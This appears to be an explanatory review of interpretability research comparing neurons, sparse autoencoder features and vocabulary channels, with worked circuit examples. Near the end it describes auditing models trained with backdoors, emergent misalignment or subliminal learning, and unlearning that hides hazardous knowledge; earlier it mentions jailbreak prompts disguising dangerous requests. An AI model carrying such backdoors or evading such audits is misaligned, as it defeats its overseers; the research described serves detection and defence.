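Four days after Tigges and colleagues published their results, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asked which prompts and documents those results were based on. testingthewaters argues that interpretability is largely meant to explain unexpected harmful behaviour and anticipate more of it, so a description has to hold on unusual text. testingthewaters also suggests that an explanation of a model's behaviour should be more informative than just reading the prompt.

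The post lists kinds of text on which descriptions might fail, including patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, strings of random words, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts and written principles that developers give special weight in training, and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules.

testingthewaters reports no experiments, so the post identifies a gap in the evidence rather than a failure. The gap is a serious one, given what happened to neuron 221 in BERT when the text changed from questions to novels. OpenAI had also warned in 2023 that high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on unfamiliar text, because they record a correlation and not the mechanism behind it. By tracing which earlier neurons drive each firing, Tigges and colleagues do get at part of the mechanism, but only for firings on the texts they used. A new kind of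 prompt could still make a neuron fire through connections that never came up there.

Researchers could test this by fixing the descriptions in advance, collecting attempts to trick the model, and having a judge use the descriptions to predict which neurons fire on each attempt. The passages on which a neuron doesn't fire should be ordinary requests on the same subjects. For example, if a prompt disguises a request for a dangerous recipe as a bedtime story, the comparison should include harmless bedtime stories and harmless recipes, so that a description can't succeed just by naming the topic.

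## Neurons compared with learned features

A direction in activation space is a weighted mixture of neurons, and a single neuron is the direction that gives that neuron a weight of 1 and all others 0. A program that can describe a neuron can therefore describe any other direction in the same way. Good descriptions of neurons are a reason to study neurons only if most other directions are harder to describe or have less effect on the network.

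### Random mixtures

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the two in image networks and found no distinction between single units and random mixtures of units. They searched for the images $x$ with the highest values of

$$\phi(x) \cdot v,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of a layer's activations and $v$ is the list of weights in the mixture. If $v$ is 1 for one unit and 0 for the rest, these are simply that unit's top images. Vitalab's *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2021), a summary of the work, reports that many of the images found with a random $v$ were also related in meaning. Szegedy and colleagues took this as a sign that the semantic information lies in the whole space of activations and not in the individual units.

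The rotation test on AlexNet supports the opposite conclusion, because it cut the number of concepts that matched a unit by 80%. In the longer account of network dissection, Zhou and colleagues reason that if most directions match some concept, a rotation should change which concepts the units match but not how many, whereas if training produces an unusual alignment between concepts and units, a rotation should destroy that alignment. In partial rotations, the number of matches fell as the researchers rotated the layer further.

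Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the rotated layer was as useful as the original. They froze the early layers of a scene classifier and retrained the later ones, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. The network can therefore perform about equally well without the alignment, even though ordinary training produces it.

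The two studies disagree partly because they used different evidence. Szegedy and colleagues judged directions by the images that activated them most, while Zhou and colleagues scored them over a whole dataset. After the rotation, one mixture's top images consistently showed heads, but it had a lower IoU than the best single unit for heads. People also found patterns in the top sentences for random directions in BERT. Top examples make almost any direction look meaningful, so the rotation test is the better evidence.

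The alignment also depends on how engineers build and train the network. Batch normalisation greatly reduced the number of matches in AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it lets a network rotate its activations more easily during training.

### Why neurons might be special

A network can benefit from lining concepts up with neurons because its nonlinear function is applied to each neuron separately. Suppose a layer's evidence is 3 for "cat" and −1 for "car", and the function replaces negative numbers with zero. If each concept has its own neuron, the activations are 3 and 0, so the layer keeps the evidence about cats and discards the evidence about cars.

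Now suppose the layer stores "cat" as (0.71, 0.71) and "car" as (0.71, −0.71). The two neurons receive 1.41 and 2.83. Both numbers are positive, so the function leaves them unchanged, and a later layer that reads out "car" still gets −1. With this arrangement the layer can't filter out one concept without affecting the other.

Arora and colleagues use the term "privileged basis" for a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way. The neurons of an MLP layer form one, but the entries of the residual stream do not. Someone could rotate the whole stream, adjust every weight that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that behaves identically.

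In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) nevertheless read concepts directly from the stream's entries. They kept only the sign of each entry and represented a concept by the set of entries whose signs agree across its words. In four language models, this separated the words for up to 175 concepts, such as animals and professions, from the rest of the vocabulary almost perfectly. But the researchers had to flip the signs of more than about 200 to 500 entries together to lower a concept's logits, so the concept lies in a pattern across many entries. Signs measured along randomly rotated axes also preserve much of the information about which vectors are similar, so showing that the stream's own entries are special would require comparing them with rotated axes.

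### The case for and against sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for better directions than the ones the architecture supplies. Given a vector $x$ of activations, it computes

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $f$ holds the activations of the learned features, $g$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. $f$ has many more entries than $x$, but training keeps most of them at zero while bringing $\hat{x}$ close to $x$.

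This works best if the network uses superposition. In the toy network that stored "cat", "car" and "piano" in two neurons, an autoencoder with three features could give one to each concept. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that researchers can often find mixtures of neurons that encode a single concept. The method also works on large models. Time reported that Anthropic's researchers had found millions of features in Claude Sonnet, though they said that finding all of the model's features would take more computing power than it took to train Claude.

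One objection to learned features is that they never reconstruct the activations exactly. In the toy network, an input with both a cat and a car has activations (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that used the three patterns as its features would give "cat" and "car" values of 0.5 each and reconstruct the activations as (0.25, 0.43), which is half as long. Researchers who trace a circuit through learned features have to put the missing part into an error term that nobody can interpret.

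The part that autoencoders miss affects how well real models predict. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting a leading autoencoder of the time into one layer made a language model about as bad at prediction as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. The usual way of reporting the error makes it look small. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 if a layer outputs only zeros, and 2.5 with the autoencoder in place. The autoencoder is said to have "recovered" 95% of the loss, but the typical probability of the right token has fallen from 13.5% to 8.2%. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that converting a loss into computing power is difficult and that autoencoders might still be useful. The estimate is also more than two years old, so current autoencoders may do better.

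Another objection is that the features depend on choices made in training the autoencoder. With a larger dictionary, a feature for fruit may split into separate features for apples, pears and plums. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might not activate on "snake" because the feature for "snake" already includes that information. Someone using the S feature to detect such words would then miss some of them for no obvious reason. A neuron can also have gaps like this, but they would at least be part of the model being studied rather than a result of how the autoencoder was trained.

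### Features from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high interpretability score shows that a feature reflects something the model learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features and used the descriptions to judge which tokens would activate them.

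In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. A random network gives the same token the same starting vector each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for the word "the", and a program can describe it correctly.

However, features in later layers of the trained models were less tied to particular tokens, while those in the random models mostly still responded to one or a few tokens. The gap in scores was also wider in the smaller models. Heap and colleagues' result is therefore a criticism of the scores, not evidence that the features of trained models are meaningless. Researchers score descriptions of neurons in much the same way, so those scores need the same control.

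Cammarata's essay offers a more direct argument against the extra step of training an autoencoder. According to Africa's summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), Cammarata found that sparse autoencoders mostly recovered copies of existing neurons. If this is generally true, researchers who train an autoencoder mostly get back, with some error, what they could have read directly from the network.

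### A circuit made of neurons

Until recently, comparisons of circuits seemed to favour learned features, which could account for a behaviour with far fewer units. Arora and colleagues traced most of this advantage to two choices in the method: where researchers measured the neurons and how they estimated each one's importance. Their experiment on subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B works as follows:

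1. Take pairs of sentence openings whose subjects differ in number, such as "The parents" and "The parent". Let $m$ be the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form.
2. Estimate how much each unit contributes to $m$.
3. Keep the $k$ units with the highest estimates as the circuit, and replace every other unit's activation with its mean.
4. Measure how well the circuit accounts for $m$ on sentences not used to choose it, and repeat for different values of $k$.

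Two numbers summarise the result. With $m$ averaged over sentences,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

$m(M)$ is measured on the intact model, $m(C)$ on the model with only the circuit left, $m(\bar{C})$ on the model with only the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ on the model with all units ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

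Suppose $m$ is 4 in the intact model and 0.5 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.65, its faithfulness is 3.15/3.5, or 0.9. If ablating the circuit leaves 1.2, its completeness is 0.7/3.5, or 0.2. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.8 would be enough for the behaviour but hardly necessary, because the rest of the model would still produce 80% of the effect on $m$ without it.

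Earlier studies usually treated the outputs of the MLP block as its "neurons". Each block in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, but its output is a vector of only 4,096 numbers, each of which mixes contributions from all the neurons. Arora and colleagues measured the activations before this mixing step, called the down-projection, and obtained circuits about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs. Because the MLP output has no privileged basis, the comparison is a practical counterpart of the rotation test.

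### Estimating each neuron's contribution

With the new measuring point, neurons performed somewhat worse than learned features. Arora and colleagues closed the gap by replacing the usual attribution method, integrated gradients, with RelP. Integrated gradients averages a neuron's gradient over several steps between its activations on the two sentences. These gradients can be noisy in deep networks, and each step needs its own backward pass.

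RelP needs only one pass. It computes

$$\text{Attr}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{replacement}}}{\partial v},$$

where $v(x)$ and $v(x')$ are the neuron's activations on the two sentences. The gradient comes from a replacement model that gives the same output on $x$ but treats the nonlinear steps as linear. For Swish, which multiplies $z$ by $1/(1+e^{-z})$, RelP holds the second factor fixed. At $z = -1.28$, for example, Swish is at its lowest point and its true gradient is zero, so an ordinary gradient would give the gate reading no credit for an output of −0.28. With the second factor fixed at 0.22, RelP credits the reading with the whole −0.28.

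When two factors are multiplied, RelP also halves the credit each receives, so that the total equals their product. The weather neuron's activation of 5.28 is 1.76 × 3. Multiplying each factor by its gradient would credit 5.28 to each, or 10.56 in total, so RelP credits 2.64 to each instead.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, so the circuit contains at most 200 different neurons, or 0.04% of the model's total. Circuits of learned features were no smaller for the same accuracy, even though the autoencoders offered 32,768 features per layer and the circuits could include the autoencoders' error terms. The researchers evaluated every circuit in the original model, so the approximations in RelP affect only which neurons they chose. Experiments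 on two Gemma 2 models supported this conclusion.

The circuit is still not easy to read. When Arora and colleagues looked for the connections that matter among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. Agreement is also a simple behaviour, and learned features might have more of an advantage on a task that draws on rarer concepts.

A much smaller project, *Do we need sparsity afterall*, supports the idea that choosing the right neurons can partly replace a learned dictionary. In about 20 hours of experiments on Gemma-2-2B, comparisons of activations across prompts often became interpretable once the analysis included only neurons with large causal effects.

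### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then asked whether neurons could reproduce a well-known result from Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers had studied how a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used cross-layer transcoders, which are learned dictionaries that imitate the computation of the MLP layers, and found features for the intermediate step, "Texas".

For the same question in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Arora and colleagues kept each neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the top five answers. This gave 257 neurons. They then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, from the database of Choi and colleagues, and sorted them by hand:

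| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to or promote |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Capitals in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts that call for a capital |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The groups match the steps that Anthropic had found in a different model using different units. To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each one's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups, but did not change it for the "state" group. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. This is specific evidence for the intermediate step, because general damage would be unlikely to make the model name a capital from the wrong state.

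However, this account covers only 9% of the circuit. The researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, leaving out 234 others that also passed the threshold. They also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. Different groups of neurons can each be enough to change an answer, so changing it with one group doesn't show that the model reaches "Austin" only through that group.

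Scaling the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23, could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This worked on most of 50 questions of this kind, with the activation scaled to between zero and twice its normal value. That range is modest compared with the factor of −3 used on entity cells. The model evidently had information about the right state, and the neuron affected whether it went on to give the capital.

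Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better ways to group and describe neurons, and have since built an automated pipeline for both. They criticize earlier circuit studies for rarely comparing learned features with neurons measured before the down-projection, so nobody knew how much the dictionaries added, but they don't claim to have shown that learned features are useless.

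### Splitting a neuron into concepts

Researchers can also start from a neuron and look for several meanings inside it. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, do this with a method called ROTATE, which uses only the model's weights and needs no text. It multiplies a neuron's weight vector $w$ by the unembedding matrix $U$ to get a score $z$ for each token, then measures how concentrated the scores are by their kurtosis:

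$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(z-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. If a neuron scores 10 on one of 100 tokens and 0 on the rest, its kurtosis is about 98. If it scores 10 on two tokens instead of one, its kurtosis is about 48. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Among neurons that earlier researchers had found to promote a single concept, the median kurtosis was higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

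A vector that mixes two concepts should therefore gain kurtosis if it turns towards either one. ROTATE searches for a rotated vector $v$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v).$$

The first term rewards concentrated scores, and the cosine keeps $v$ close to the original vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the result a vocabulary channel. To avoid finding the same channel again, the method then masks the tokens that stand out in it and repeats the search until it has 50 channels.

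They tested channels from the gate weights of 100 random neurons in each of four layers, two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two in Gemma-2-2B-it. For each channel, a language model wrote 40 sentences that fitted its description and 40 that didn't. The neuron responded significantly more strongly to the fitting sentences for 46% to 71% of channels, depending on the layer. The figure was 33% to 49% for the closest features from sparse autoencoders, and 17% to 25% for a random baseline. The comparison somewhat favours the channels, because the autoencoders were trained to reconstruct activations rather than decompose weights.

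The channels also improved descriptions of whole neurons. Descriptions that combined a neuron's channels won head-to-head comparisons two to three times as often as those based on its strongest examples. The combined descriptions could include meanings missing from the strongest examples.

A channel can act somewhat like a separate part of a neuron's input. Removing one from the gate weights lowered the neuron's activation on matching examples and preserved it on others. But the neuron always adds its whole output vector, so it can't promote the concept in one output channel without also promoting the concepts in its other channels. Splitting neurons into channels also leaves more to interpret. At 50 output channels per neuron, Llama's 458,752 neurons would have about 23 million.

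### Detection, steering and auditing

In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with trained tools on practical safety tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using their top passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readings, without labelled examples. The descriptions still have to be generated, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that computing the J-lens matrices is an extra step compared with applying the unembedding directly.

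The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is reasonable for detectors that need no labels. A classifier can combine many weak signals and learn to ignore a neuron's irrelevant firings.

In steering, the neurons did about as well as trained methods. A researcher adds a neuron's output vector directly, so it doesn't matter that the neuron normally fires on varied inputs, as long as the vector has a consistent effect.

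Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to audit models that had gained hidden behaviours through further training. Some had backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes much broader misbehaviour, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. By comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, the researchers found neurons behind the trained behaviour and built auditing methods that worked from the weights. The comparison is possible because further training reuses the neurons' existing functions. An autoencoder trained on the original model might fit the changed one less well, and a new one could learn different features.

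They also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and studying the neurons helped explain how the methods hid it.

### Which unit suits which task

The best unit depends on what the researcher has to work with and which part of the model is of interest:

| Task | Better starting point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
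| Flagging harmful text, with labelled examples | A trained classifier | It can combine many signals |
| Flagging harmful text, without labels | Neurons | They need no training for each new category |
| Steering | Neurons or trained directions | They work about equally well |
| Tracing a computation through MLP layers | Neurons | Circuits are as small, with no reconstruction error |
| Comparing a model before and after further training | Neurons | Each neuron has a counterpart in the other model |
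| Finding unknown concepts in the residual stream | Learned features | The stream's entries are not a privileged basis |
| Listing everything one neuron can respond to or promote | Vocabulary channels | Top examples miss some of its meanings |

The recommendation to use learned features in the residual stream is based more on theory than on direct comparison, and it fits the view that superposition is common there even if it is rare in neurons. A learned feature can also be more convenient when a concept is spread over hundreds of neurons and the researcher only wants to know whether the concept is present.

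Some safety work may need neither neurons nor learned features. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into interpretable components. It now prioritises work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words. An investigator who wants to know what a model was "thinking" when it broke a rule may learn more from a rough summary of the model's internal state than from an exact list of 257 neurons.
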